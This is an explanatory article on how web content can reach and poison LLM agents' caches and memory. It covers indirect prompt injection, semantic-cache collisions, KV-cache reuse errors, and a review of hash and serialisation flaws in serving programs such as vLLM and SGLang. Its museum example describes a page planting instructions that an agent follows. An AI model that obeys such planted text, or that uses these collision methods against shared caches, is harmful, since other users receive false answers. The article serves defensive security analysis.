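# How content published on the web can poison the caches and memory of LLM agents

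## How web content reaches an agent and its caches

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue a sequence of words. An LLM agent is an LLM that takes actions with tools, such as searching the web, opening pages or editing files. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, since anyone can publish a web page, an image or a PDF.

Running a large model takes time and costs money, so operators of LLM agents use caches, which store earlier results for reuse. Many agents also keep notes between sessions. Someone who only publishes content on the web might be able to get that content, or something derived from it, into these caches or notes and so change the answers other people receive. Whether this works depends on how a page reaches the model and what the system keeps afterwards.

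### From a search to an answer

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes in *Web fetch tool* how its models read web pages. The model runs a web search, selects the most promising results, fetches the full content of those pages and then writes an answer, with citations if the developer has turned them on. The model decides when to fetch, but it can open only addresses that the user supplied or that an earlier search or fetch returned. Anthropic imposes this limit to make it harder for anyone to steal private data through a web address. The model can still read pages written by anyone, because search results include them.

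The tool retrieves the text of web pages and PDFs. The version that Anthropic released in February 2026 does not run JavaScript, so it misses text that a site assembles in the visitor's browser. It can let the model write a short program that filters the page before any of it enters the model's input. An average web page is roughly 2,500 tokens, the word fragments that language models work with, and a research paper in PDF is about 125,000. Developers can set a maximum length, and the tool cuts off any text beyond it.

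The tool also keeps copies of the pages it fetches, so an agent may read an outdated version. In a later release, Anthropic added a setting, on by default, that lets the tool return stored copies. Anthropic advises developers to turn it off only when a user explicitly asks for the latest content or when the source changes quickly.

Before the model can use a page, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. *Visual Cache Reuse for Efficient Multimodal Inference* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages for processing images. First, the system divides the image into patches, and a separate network, the encoder, turns the patches into visual tokens. A single image may produce thousands of them, often far more than the text around it. Second, the visual tokens join the text tokens in one sequence, which the model processes in full.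 In each layer, it computes and stores a key and a value for every token, two lists of numbers that let later tokens refer back to earlier ones. These stored keys and values are called the KV cache. Third, the model writes its answer one token at a time, using the KV cache instead of computing the earlier keys and values again.

### What each cache stores

Most caches in these systems follow the same routine, which *Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes for the main open-source programs that serve language models. The system converts an input into a standard form and computes from it a cache key, the label it uses to store a result and look it up again. If it finds a stored result, called a cache hit, it reuses that result. Otherwise, it does the work and stores the new result. Returning the right result therefore depends on the key. A collision occurs when a cache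 treats two different inputs as the same, and the paper sets out four design rules that a cache must satisfy to avoid returning the wrong result.

*Rethinking Caching for LLM Serving Systems* (2025) describes the simplest kind of cache, which stores a response and serves it again when an identical input arrives. People seldom phrase requests identically, so operators also use caches that can reuse part of an earlier computation or accept inputs that differ somewhat.

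A prefix cache is a KV cache that the system reuses when a new request begins with the same tokens as an earlier one. *Automatic Prefix Caching*, from the documentation of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, explains the lookup. vLLM splits the token sequence into blocks and computes a hash, or short fingerprint, for each. The hash covers the block's tokens, the previous block's hash and, if the request contains an image, a fingerprint of that image. A block therefore matches only if everything before it matches too. In one example, each block holds four tokens and a new request shares its first ten tokens with an earlier one. vLLM reuses the first two blocks and recomputes the rest, because only half of the third block's tokens match.

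Web pages routinely enter this cache. OpenAI's reusable prefixes can include tool results and images, as well as the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. When OpenAI chooses the cut-off points itself, one can fall directly after a tool's result, which for a browsing agent may be a page it has just opened. The cache holds the KV states, not the tokens themselves. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes a similar arrangement, in which the states stay in memory for five minutes by default, with the timer restarting each time a request uses them, or for an hour at a higher price. OpenAI keeps the states for at least 30 minutes with its recent models, or at least 12 hours if the developer pays more, and can keep them for up to 24 hours with some older models.

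Anthropic never shares prefix caches between organisations, and on several platforms it also separates workspaces within an organisation. OpenAI likewise limits sharing to members of one organisation, according to its *Prompt Caching 101*. On a server that runs vLLM, the operator decides who shares a cache. Tenants, meaning users or organisations that share a service, use the same cache unless the operator gives their requests different salts, which are extra values added to the first hash to keep cache entries separate.

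A prefix cache that works correctly does not change what the model writes, which greatly limits the risk. Suppose an agent has read a misleading page and the cache holds the KV states for it. Another user's request can reuse those states only if it contains the same page after the same preceding text, in which case the model would have read the page anyway. In a hash collision, however, a request could pick up states from text it does not contain. The vLLM project acknowledges that its earlier versions did not guarantee freedom from collisions. Since version 0.11, vLLM has used SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, by default.

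A multimodal cache stores processed images, video or audio and looks them up by a hash of the input. LMCache's *Encoder caching* describes a version that stores the encoder's output, so the encoder runs only once when two requests contain the same image. *VLCache* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also reuses the image's KV states, even when the image appears in a new conversation after different text. It recomputes only 2 to 5 per cent of the visual tokens to correct for the changed context. Both designs require the same image, but VisMemo, built by Gao and colleagues, can reuse parts of the stored data for images that merely look alike, such as two screenshots of one program. On a trace of real production traffic, this raised the hit rate from 27.78 to 61.45 per cent. Unlike exact matching, however, this approach can miss a small change that matters to the question, such as one figure in a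 table, when most of the image is unchanged. VisMemo therefore recomputes selected patches instead of relying on overall resemblance.

A semantic cache stores whole questions and their finished answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, explain the steps using GPTCache, the first open-source implementation and still the largest. One model turns the incoming question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that a program can measure its similarity to others. GPTCache finds the stored questions with the closest embeddings, and a second, slower model scores how similar each one is to the new question. If the best score reaches the threshold, 0.8 by default, the user receives the stored answer and the language model doesn't run. Otherwise the model answers, and GPTCache stores the new question and answer. By default it holds 1,000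 such pairs and discards old ones to make room. Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba offer simplified versions in their clouds, and Alibaba's keeps each entry for ten seconds by default.

The savings come from serving one user's answer to another, because a single user rarely asks nearly the same thing twice. According to Wu, Wang and colleagues, applications can also cache program code, retrieved documents, or the tool calls an agent made in response to a question. A stored answer may not fit a new question, however. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Similarity Is Not Validity* that an embedding can lose the information that separates a valid hit from an invalid one.

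### Other places where web content can stay

Caches are distinct from four related places that hold information. The context window is the text and images available to a model while it works on a request. Persistent memory consists of notes that an agent keeps between sessions and reads later. A retrieval collection is a searchable set of documents from which a system adds passages to a model's input. Model weights are the numbers inside a model that are set by training, and web text affects them only if a developer trains on it.

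| Where | What it holds | How a later request gets at it | Usual lifetime | Who may share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Instructions, conversation, pages just read | No lookup; the application sends it again with each turn | One conversation | Normally one user |
| Prefix cache | KV states for earlier tokens | Identical opening tokens | Minutes to about a day at commercial services | One organisation at Anthropic and OpenAI; on a vLLM server, everyone with the same salt or none |
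| Multimodal cache | Processed images, video or audio | Hash of the input; in VisMemo also resemblance | Until the system needs the space | Requests to the same serving system |
| Semantic cache | Finished answers | A similar enough question | Ten seconds at Alibaba's default; in GPTCache until newer entries push it out | Users of the same application, by design |
| Persistent memory | The agent's own notes | The agent reads or searches its notes | Until someone deletes or overwrites them | Often one user, sometimes a team or several applications |
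| Retrieval collection | Documents and passages | A search for relevant passages | Until someone removes the document | Everyone whose requests search it |
| Model weights | Patterns from the training data | No lookup; every request uses them | As long as the model stays in service | Everyone who uses the model |

Besides lifetime and sharing, the stores differ in how easily an outsider can write to them. Retrieval collections and weights serve many people for a long time, but an outsider generally can't change them just by asking a question. Wu, Ying and colleagues note that attacks on retrieval collections typically require the ability to upload or modify documents. With a semantic cache, any question that misses the cache creates a new entry, which other people's questions can then hit.

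### Four steps from page to later answer

For a published page to affect somebody else's answer, four things have to happen:

1. Publication: someone puts the content on the web.
2. Reading: an agent finds it and takes it into its model's input.
3. Storage: the system keeps something derived from it, such as KV states, an encoded image, an answer or a note.
4. Reuse: a later request, possibly another person's, draws on what the system stored.

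An attack through a web page can fail at any step between publication and the reuse of a cached entry. A search engine may rank the page too low, the agent may prefer another source, the application may have no shared cache, or the entry may expire before anyone asks a similar question. A test of one step therefore provides little evidence about the next. For example, a count of instructions planted on websites measures only publication, while an experiment that sends requests straight to a caching system starts at storage and doesn't test whether a web page would get that far.

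Web content can enter a cache through the key or the stored answer. It enters through the key when the system computes the key from input that includes the content. If an image on a web page gets the same key as a different image, the cache will return data for the wrong image. Some applications also add retrieved passages to a user's question before the semantic cache computes its embedding, and Wu, Ying and colleagues point out that the passages then help determine which stored answer matches.

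When a model reads a misleading web page and gives a false answer, the cache can store that answer even though the key is sound. A better hash function removes collisions between keys, but it doesn't correct a false answer stored under the right key.

### The museum with the wrong opening hours

Suppose a museum closes at five on Thursdays but its website lists eight. Ana asks a travel assistant, an LLM agent with a semantic cache in front of it, how late the museum is open on Thursday. The cache holds nothing similar, so the agent searches, opens the museum's page and answers "eight o'clock", and the cache stores Ana's question with that answer. Later Ben asks when the museum shuts on Thursdays. If the similarity score is 0.86, above the threshold of 0.8, Ben receives Ana's answer and the agent never opens the page. He is told eight o'clock even if the museum has since corrected its website.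 With Alibaba's ten-second default, he would have had to ask almost immediately after Ana. With GPTCache's defaults, the answer could stay cached until enough newer entries pushed it out.

If the museum's web editor made a typing mistake, this is an ordinary error rather than an attack. It is still a nuisance, because the cache has passed the error on to one more person and made it last longer.

Now suppose the page lists the correct hours but also contains text telling the model to give a different closing time. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in content the model reads rather than in the user's own message. If the agent follows them, the harm is done once Ana reads the answer, even if no cache is involved.

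Cache poisoning means causing a cache to store a result that is wrong for later requests, in this example Ben's, or that an attacker chose for them. An injection on the page could cause this, and so could deliberately falsified hours with no hidden instruction. An attacker could also leave the museum's website alone and send the assistant a question designed to put a false answer into the shared cache. Poisoning therefore does not require an injection. An injection leads to poisoning only if the agent obeys the planted text, the system stores the result and someone else's request retrieves it, which often doesn't happen.

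The other caches would handle the museum's page differently. A prefix cache might hold the page's KV states, but Ben's new conversation would not use them because it does not contain the page. If the hours appeared in a photograph of the museum's door, a multimodal cache would store the encoded photograph and reuse it for requests that include the same photograph. Ben would be misled only if his request also included that photograph, or if the cache wrongly matched a different picture to the stored one.

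### Where the concern comes from

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a model retrieves outside material, an attacker can reach it remotely by placing instructions where a search is likely to find them. Researchers had previously mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues called delivery through public websites and social media posts passive and delivery by email active, and noted that an attacker could use search engine optimisation to raise a page's ranking. They also found that text on a page could influence the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser even when the text was invisible to a human reader.

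Many LLM applications are vulnerable to injected instructions because they put the developer's instructions and other people's data into a single stretch of natural language, with no reliable way to mark where one ends and the other begins. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness and reports confirmed injected instructions on 9,676 pages in a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses.

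Greshake and colleagues already saw that an injection might outlast the conversation in which a model read it. Their list of threats includes a model copying the injected instructions into its own memory or into memory shared with other applications. These threats cover storage and reuse in persistent memory, but Greshake and colleagues did not extend the idea to caches of answers or encoded images.

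Wu, Ying and colleagues link public web content to caches in their threat model, the part of a security paper that sets out what an attacker can do. Most of it describes an attacker who behaves like an ordinary customer, sends requests to a service, observes the answers and response times, and may share a cache with the victim. One other sentence adds that the attacker can "publish multimodal content on the open web" (images, video and audio as well as text), which the targeted agents may crawl.

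That sentence about publication and reading is an assumption rather than a finding. In the experiments that follow it, Wu, Ying and colleagues submit their inputs directly to their own serving software. For example, they send the images in their multimodal test straight to a moderation system they built on vLLM, rather than having an agent find them on a website. Wu, Wang and colleagues assume less in their paper on semantic caches for the same conference. Their attacker's main capability is sending questions to the service like any other user, and their model doesn't involve publishing on the web.

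## Formal arguments about when a cache returns the wrong result

A cache can return a wrong result because it matched a request to the wrong entry, or because the entry was already wrong when the system stored it. Most of the formal work concerns matching. It can prove what a given kind of match guarantees, but some of its conclusions about security go further than the proofs.

### A general model and four rules

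Wu, Ying and colleagues describe prefix, multimodal and semantic caches with the same two equations. The first produces the key:

*k* = *H*(*S*(*d*, *m*), *id*)

Here *d* is the input, such as the pixels of an image, and *m* is its metadata, such as the image's width and height. *S* serialises the two, which means that it writes them out as one string of bytes. *H* computes the key *k* from that string and, optionally, from *id*, a label for the tenant who sent the request. The second equation describes the lookup:

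*v* = *F*(*R*(*k*, *K*), *V*)

*R* searches the stored keys *K* for one that matches *k*, and *F* fetches that key's value *v* from the stored values *V*. Wu, Ying and colleagues set out four rules for these steps.

| Rule | Requirement | What fails when a cache breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound serialisation | Two inputs may produce the same bytes only if they are equivalent in meaning | The cache confuses inputs before it computes a key. If it writes out an image's pixels but not its width and height, images of different shapes can produce the same bytes |
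| Separate namespaces | Requests with different tenant labels must get different keys | One tenant's request can retrieve an entry that another tenant created |
| Collision-resistant hashing | Two different byte strings must have only a negligible chance of getting the same key | A request receives the result computed for a different input, even though the system wrote out both inputs correctly |
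| Safe retrieval | The cache may return a value only on an exact or similarity match that also respects the other rules | The lookup accepts an entry that merely resembles the request, and the user gets the answer to another question |

Faults in serialisation and faults in hashing can both give different inputs the same key, but they need different fixes. If two images produce identical bytes, every hash function will give them the same key, so a stronger hash doesn't help. The hashing rule allows a negligible chance of collision because a hash maps unlimited inputs to a limited number of keys, so some inputs must share a key. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, and finding any two inputs that collide by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than anyone can make.

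Mixing tenants' namespaces in a prefix cache that works correctly doesn't change anyone's answer, but it can harm privacy, because an unusually fast response reveals that someone else has sent the same text. In a semantic cache, one tenant may receive an answer written for another. Addagada (2026) points out in *Governing the KV Cache* that a secret salt separates hashed keys, but no salt reliably makes two embeddings less similar, so a semantic cache needs a separate index for each tenant.

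Wu, Ying and colleagues offer the rules as design guidelines and don't prove that a cache following them always returns the right result. Such a cache can still return a wrong result, because no rule requires the stored value to be correct. The museum assistant could follow all four rules and still tell Ben "eight o'clock". The retrieval rule also doesn't specify how similar two keys must be, and deciding this is the main difficulty with semantic caches.

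### A lookup with cosine similarity

Semantic caches commonly compare embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers treated as arrows. To compute it, multiply the numbers in matching positions, add the products and divide by the lengths of both arrows:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The length |*a*| is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

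Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show how a lookup works. Suppose the cache has stored a question with the embedding (1, 0), and a new question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. Both embeddings have length 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so their similarity is also 0.8. With a threshold of 0.8, this is just enough for a hit, and the user receives the stored answer. A question at (0.79, 0.61) would score about 0.79, so the model would have to answer it.

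Suppose a third question has the embedding (0.8, −0.6). It also scores 0.8 against the stored question, so the cache returns the same answer. But its similarity to the second question is only 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so the cache would not treat those two as equivalent if it compared them directly. This can't happen with exact keys, because two keys that both equal a third also equal each other.

### Locality and collision resistance

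Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argue that semantic caches are inherently open to attack. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. An embedding that serves as a cache key is a kind of fuzzy hash, one that sends similar inputs to the same key.
2. The cache saves work only if differently worded versions of a question match. Its keys therefore need locality, meaning that similar inputs stay close together.
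3. A secure hash needs the avalanche effect, in which a small change to the input changes the output greatly and unpredictably. In its strict form, flipping one input bit flips each output bit with a probability of one half.
4. Keys can't keep similar inputs together and also scatter them, so a semantic cache gives up collision resistance in return for more hits.
5. An attacker can therefore easily write a question that means something different from a victim's question but matches it in the cache.

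There is little to dispute in the first two premises, which describe how a semantic cache works. The third conflates collision resistance with the avalanche effect. A hash can resist collisions without a full avalanche effect. For example, a key could consist of a text's SHA-256 hash followed by the text's first letter. Changing the text's last word would not change that letter, so the key lacks a full avalanche effect. But two texts with the same key must also have the same SHA-256 hash, so collisions are as hard to find as they are for SHA-256 alone.

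Cryptographers have also built hashes that preserve a form of closeness and still withstand an attacker. *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions* (Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin, 2021) constructs short hashes that a program can use to test whether two inputs differ in fewer than a chosen number of positions. An attacker who knows the hash function and picks both inputs still can't find a pair for which the test gives the wrong result. This contradicts premise 4 as a general statement about hashes.

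It doesn't provide a safe semantic cache, though, because the number of differing positions is a poor measure of meaning. For example, "now open" and "not open" differ in only one letter. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025) extends the approach to a distance that adds up the differences between numbers, but protects against only one of the two kinds of error. It leaves Euclidean (straight-line) distance to future work, which is the case closest to semantic caching because Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank pairs identically for embeddings of length 1. Even a solution for Euclidean distance would protect only the comparison of embeddings, so an attacker could still look for a misleading text that the embedding model places near an innocent one.

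Zhang, Liu and colleagues also prove that the share of a stored answer's hits that are wrong is at least 1 − *g*/*h*, where *h* is the probability that an incoming question matches that answer and *g* is the probability that the answer is right for an incoming question. If the answer suits 5 per cent of incoming questions and the cache returns it for 8 per cent, at least 1 − 5/8, or 37.5 per cent, of those hits are wrong. If the cache returns it for only 4 per cent, the bound is −25 per cent, which gives no information about how many hits are wrong.

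The proof relies on counting, since correct hits can't outnumber the questions that the answer suits. It holds for any matching rule, including exact comparison, and doesn't involve embeddings or an attacker. The bound is correct, but it doesn't establish that locality conflicts with security, or that collisions are easy to find, which is the last step of the argument. Zhang, Liu and colleagues assert that last step and support it with experiments in which they find many collisions.

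The argument supports the narrower conclusion that a similarity score above a fixed threshold can't guarantee a correct answer. It doesn't prove that every semantic cache is exploitable. If each user has a separate cache, for instance, a collision can't carry one user's planted answer to another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues accept this but object that separate caches produce fewer hits and take more storage, because they hold near-identical entries for different users.

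*vCache* (2025) also describes a semantic cache with a statistical guarantee, in which the operator sets a maximum error rate and the cache learns a separate similarity threshold for each stored question. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) reproduces the decision rule from the published code and explains the steps. Each entry records how similar incoming questions were to the stored one and whether the stored answer was correct for them. Until this history holds six observations, two of them artificial starting values, the cache always sends the question to the model. It then fits a curve that predicts correctness from similarity and estimates how uncertain the resulting threshold is. Finally, it chooses at random between reusing the answer and asking the model again, with the odds set to keep the expected error rate below the operator's limit.

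This guarantee holds, but only on average. A curve fitted to ordinary questions may not describe a question that somebody designed to score highly. The guarantee also depends on the standard for correctness. If the standard is the model's fresh answer, and the model reads the same misleading page again, the false stored answer will appear to be right.

### Similar questions and valid answers

Zhang, Yao and colleagues replace the comparison with hashes with a more direct test. They count a cache hit as valid if the stored answer fully satisfies the new question, including the facts it asks for and any constraints or instructions. This test checks the stored answer against the new question, whereas similarity compares only the two questions. Suppose someone asks for the tallest mountain in the Alps, and the cache has stored "the Matterhorn" under exactly those words. The similarity is 1, but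 the hit is invalid because the tallest mountain is Mont Blanc.

For each stored question *k*, they define the accepted queries *A*ₖ, which score at or above the threshold, and the valid queries *V*ₖ, for which the stored answer is right. Ideally, the two sets would be identical. If a valid query is not accepted, the model answers it again, which costs money. Queries that are accepted but not valid get wrong answers, and poisoning adds other people's questions to this group.

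A similarity threshold can separate valid from invalid queries only if every valid query scores higher than every invalid one. Xin and Abouelseoud give the example of "How do I pause my subscription" and "How do I cancel my subscription", which score as highly similar but need different answers. Suppose the cache holds the question about cancelling, and the question about pausing scores 0.93 against it, while "I want to stop being billed for good" scores 0.88. Any threshold low enough to accept the billing query, which is valid, also accepts the question about pausing, which is invalid.

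Such overlaps are common in ordinary traffic. Zhang, Yao and colleagues replayed three public benchmarks with a threshold of 0.90 and no attacker. Only 15.8 per cent of hits were valid on prompts from a chatbot comparison site, 14.2 per cent on search queries and 53.3 per cent on classification tasks. Xin and Abouelseoud found that a loose fixed threshold produced wrong answers for 11 to 34 per cent of requests on the benchmarks they used. These error rates are lower partly because they are shares of all requests, including those the cache didn't answer. Xin and Abouelseoud also had people check some of the benchmarks' correctness labels without knowing what the labels were. The labels proved unreliable for highly similar questions, so they concluded that the absolute error rates are overstated. This probably affects the figures of Zhang, Yao and colleagues too, since two of their benchmarks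 come from the same source. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) reports, citing the work on vCache, that scores for correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily and that the best threshold varies widely from entry to entry.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues show that other ways of comparing embeddings are also limited, though they might do better than cosine similarity. By the data processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, embeddings can't hold more information about validity than the texts they came from. If the texts contain relevant information that the embeddings have lost, no method that uses only the embeddings can recover it. This doesn't establish how much information an embedding model loses for a given pair of questions, but it explains why some defences go back to the original text.

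Reading the text isn't always enough either. Zhang, Yao and colleagues assume that the model answers every ordinary wording of the target question correctly, so an attacker has to add something to the question to get a false answer. This assumption fails when an agent believes a misleading web page. Ana's and Ben's questions about the museum were both ordinary. A program couldn't tell from either question, or from the answer "eight o'clock", that the page was wrong, so it would have to consult another source.

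A correct answer can also become wrong after the cache has stored it. If the museum really does start closing at eight next month, the stored answer will be out of date, but its similarity scores will stay the same. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in *Many Steps into One*, both for stored answers and for the notes that agents keep. Several systems decide whether to trust a note by counting how often it has helped or failed. ExpeL, for example, gives a new note two points, adds one for each vote in favour, subtracts one for each vote against and deletes the note at zero.

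Suppose each use produces one vote, and a change in the facts makes a note wrong in a quarter of its uses. The note gains a point three times as often as it loses one, so its score tends to rise. Starting from two points, the probability that it ever reaches zero is (0.25/0.75)², or one in nine, so the system has about an 89 per cent chance of keeping the outdated note indefinitely. A note that had already collected more points would be even more likely to stay. Zhou and colleagues show that a failure should count about seven times as much as a success when the failure rate rises from 5 to 25 per cent. Their analysis requires a way to check answers, which many web assistants lack.

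### Why KV values depend on earlier text

A semantic cache can return the wrong result by matching a query to the wrong stored question. A KV cache can return the wrong keys and values even when it matches the right passage exactly, because a passage's keys and values depend on the text before it.

The sentence "It closes at five" could follow a sentence about a museum or one about a café. The model starts with the same numbers for the word "it" either way. In the first layer, attention gives each token a weighted average of information from itself and earlier tokens, so "it" picks up information about the museum or the café. The second layer computes its keys and values from this mixture, so they differ between the two texts. *Adaptive KV Cache Reuse for Fast Long-Context LLM Serving* (2026) gives the general formula, in which each layer multiplies a token's current state by fixed matrices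 to get its key and value. After the first layer, that state already includes information from the preceding context.

As a simplified example, suppose the passage itself contributes 1 and attention gives the earlier text a quarter of the weight. If the museum sentence contributes 3, the result is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. If the café sentence contributes −1, the result is 0.5. A cache that stored values based on 1.5 and reused them after the café sentence would give the model a representation of the passage that still reflects the museum sentence.

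*Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?* (Peng, Tang and Jia, 2026) proves an exact version of this for the first layer, when a system processes a passage alone and later places it after other text. The error in the attention output has two parts. The first is the share of attention that the passage would have given to the earlier text, multiplied by the difference between what the earlier text and the passage contribute. With the museum sentence in front, this is 0.25 × (3 − 1) = 0.5, the difference between the output of 1.5 with that sentence and 1 without it. The second part comes from the change of position and disappears if the passage starts in the same place. *Fast to Start, Slow to Finish* (2026) reports measurements in which tokens in a passage gave between 10 and 47 per cent of their attention in the middle and upper layers to the passages before it.

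Exact prefix reuse avoids the problem. These language models process text from left to right, so the keys and values for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) state formally in *HIJACKKV* that if two requests begin with the same tokens and the model is deterministic, the stored keys and values for those tokens equal the ones it would compute afresh. They conclude that prefix caches are secure. This conclusion holds only if the cache has matched identical tokens, which depends on the rules for serialisation and hashing. In a hash collision, the cache matches different tokens.

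Matching exact prefixes is of limited use when an agent reads several documents, because the selection and order of documents change between requests. Some systems therefore reuse a passage's KV values wherever the passage appears. In a simple example from *KVBoost* (2026), a prompt consists of passages 1, 2 and 3, and the cache holds passage 2 from another prompt. A different passage preceded it there, so the stored values reflect that passage instead of passage 1. *KV Packet* (2026) distinguishes the change in position from the change in context. Many current models encode position by rotating the keys, so the system can correct the position with one more rotation, but this does not supply the missing context.

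Reusing cached passages at any position causes errors even without an attacker. Peng and colleagues tested three models on four collections of questions. For each model, they selected questions that it answered correctly when it processed the supplied passages together, but could not answer without them. When the system processed the passages separately and then joined them, the model failed to answer between 19 and 100 per cent of these questions correctly. The failure rate was usually higher when the other passages were of the same kind as the one with the answer. In one example, the model wrongly named an actress from a similar passage.

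Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Kamera*, found a more limited effect in two-page documents. Accuracy stayed at 57 per cent on questions that needed only one page. On questions that required connecting the two pages, it fell from 41 to 28 per cent with one type of model and from 28 to 15 per cent with another. They argue that no accuracy is lost when the answer can be read from a single passage. The results of Peng and colleagues contradict this as a general rule, since their answers also lay in a single passage, but one among 13 or more instead of two.

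The security of a cache depends on how its stored values were computed. If the system processes every passage alone before storing it, the values may be inaccurate, but they contain no trace of another user's text. If it stores values computed during somebody's request, they also depend on the text that came before the passage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues consider this second design, with a cache that several users share. They assume that different preceding texts always lead to different internal states, and deduce that the stored values can't equal the correct ones. They call such caches inherently insecure.

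The deduction shows that the values differ, but it does not show that an attacker can choose the effect. Zhang and colleagues measured the difference by comparing the same passage after various preceding texts, and found deviations of about 50 per cent in the keys and 25 per cent in the values. Random noise of 20 per cent was enough to change the model's output. Dictating an output is harder than changing it, and their evidence that an attacker can do so comes from attack experiments.

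The measurements in *Fast to Start, Slow to Finish* suggest that ordinary preceding texts shift a passage's values in much the same way. Averaging over other real contexts removed most of the error, leaving 4 to 22 per cent of it in the keys and 8 to 37 per cent in the values. This helps engineers correct for normal use, but it puts no upper limit on the error that an unusual text, chosen for its effect, could cause.

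### Likelihood, persistence and reach

None of these proofs gives the probability that a real user will receive a poisoned answer. That depends on what people ask, how they word it, what the cache already holds and whether they share a cache. Wu, Ying and colleagues name three practical obstacles to an attack that aren't in their equations. Frequent legitimate requests can keep the correct entry in the cache, so a false one never replaces it. Usage limits and charges restrict how much an attacker can try. The false answer also has to persuade the person who reads it.

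It is just as hard to derive how long a false answer will stay in the cache. The proofs about matching assume that an entry is already stored and cover only which requests will retrieve it. The entry's lifetime depends on the operator's settings and the traffic, so two services with identical matching rules can keep the same false answer for very different lengths of time.

The formal attack models also barely cover web pages. Zhang, Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who sends questions to the service, as do Zhang, Yao and colleagues. Zhang, Wang and colleagues assume one who submits text to it directly. Of the four steps from page to later answer, the theory helps only with reuse, and only after somebody has measured the traffic. In the equations of Wu, Ying and colleagues, *d* is an input that has already arrived, and no term represents whether an agent would have found it.

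## Code reviews and vulnerability reports

A reviewer can check whether a real cache follows the formal rules by reading its source code, working out which parts of an input go into the key, and looking for different inputs that the program would treat as the same. This can show that a defect exists, but not that anyone has exploited it or that a picture or page an agent found on the web would trigger it.

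### Ten programs under review

Wu and colleagues reviewed ten open-source programs and presented the results at a security conference in February 2026. The code they describe is older, such as vLLM 0.6.4, and vLLM's developers have since fixed the reported defects. The table shows each cache as Wu and colleagues described it, the rule it broke, and what its developers did afterwards.

| Program | Cache | How it found entries | Rule broken | Response |
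|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Prefix | Python's built-in hash | Collision-resistant hashing | Random starting value, later SHA-256 |
| vLLM | Multimodal | BLAKE3 hash of incomplete image data | Sound serialisation | Hash now covers the image's shape and colours |
| SGLang | Prefix | Direct comparison of tokens | None for text | None needed |
| SGLang | Multimodal | Shortened SHA-256, or a simplified xxHash | Collision-resistant hashing | Acknowledged, no completed repair listed |
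| AIBrix (ByteDance) | Prefix | xxHash | Collision-resistant hashing | Random starting value |
| LMDeploy (Shanghai AI Lab) | Prefix | Python's built-in hash | Collision-resistant hashing | Acknowledged, no completed repair listed |
| rtp-llm (Alibaba) | Prefix | Jenkins hash | Collision-resistant hashing | Acknowledged, no completed repair listed |
| TGI (Hugging Face) | Prefix | xxHash | Collision-resistant hashing | None listed |
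| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | Prefix and multimodal | FNV-like hash for text, SHA-256 for images | None found | Adopted vLLM's new way of writing out images |
| GPTCache (Zilliz) | Semantic | Similarity of embeddings | Safe retrieval | Optional check by a language model |
| ModelCache (Ant), LangChain | Semantic | Similarity of embeddings | Safe retrieval | None listed |

Five of the seven prefix caches used fast, non-cryptographic hash functions that Wu and colleagues judged open to collisions. These functions spread ordinary inputs evenly over the keys, which is enough for quick lookups, but they do little to stop someone from finding two inputs with the same key. TensorRT-LLM also used a non-cryptographic function for text, although Wu and colleagues list its prefix cache as free of collisions.

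vLLM and SGLang both used strong hash functions for images and still ended up with weak keys. vLLM left out part of the image before hashing it. SGLang hashed the whole image but then discarded most of the result. It kept 30 bits for the number that represents an image in the token sequence, which allows about a billion different keys. Someone free to choose both images would need only about 33,000 attempts to find two with the same key. SGLang later added a separate image cache that kept 64 bits, and Wu and colleagues produced a colliding pair for that as well. For images already in GPU memory, SGLang used the simplified xxHash, which has no resistance to deliberate collisions.

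A weak image key can also cause errors in a prefix cache that handles text correctly. SGLang compares tokens directly, so two different texts can't match by accident. But when the same number represented two different images in the token sequence, SGLang treated the sequences as identical and reused KV states computed for the wrong image.

vLLM made a similar mistake with video and with tensors, which are arrays of numbers that another program has already prepared. It left out their dimensions too. Audio escaped the problem because vLLM turned each recording into a single list of numbers, which can have only one shape.

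Wu and colleagues found another gap in serialisation. Some tokenizers replace any word that contains an unfamiliar character with the same "unknown" token, so different texts can become identical sequences. This is harmless in a prefix cache, because the model would have received the same tokens without the cache. It could be harmful in a semantic cache if the embedding model loses a word that the answering model receives intact.

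The developers of the semantic caches meant them to match similar questions, so the caches contain no programming error. Wu and colleagues treat mixing up tenants' namespaces as a risk wherever an operator fails to set up isolation, but they don't identify a program that does this.

OpenAI, Google and other companies don't publish the code of their caches, so outsiders can only guess at their hash functions and serialisation. Wu and colleagues found that Apple's ml-ferret and Hugging Face's Diffusers identify images by their pixel data alone, as vLLM did. This doesn't show that either project can give one user data from another user's image, because the users would also have to share a cache.

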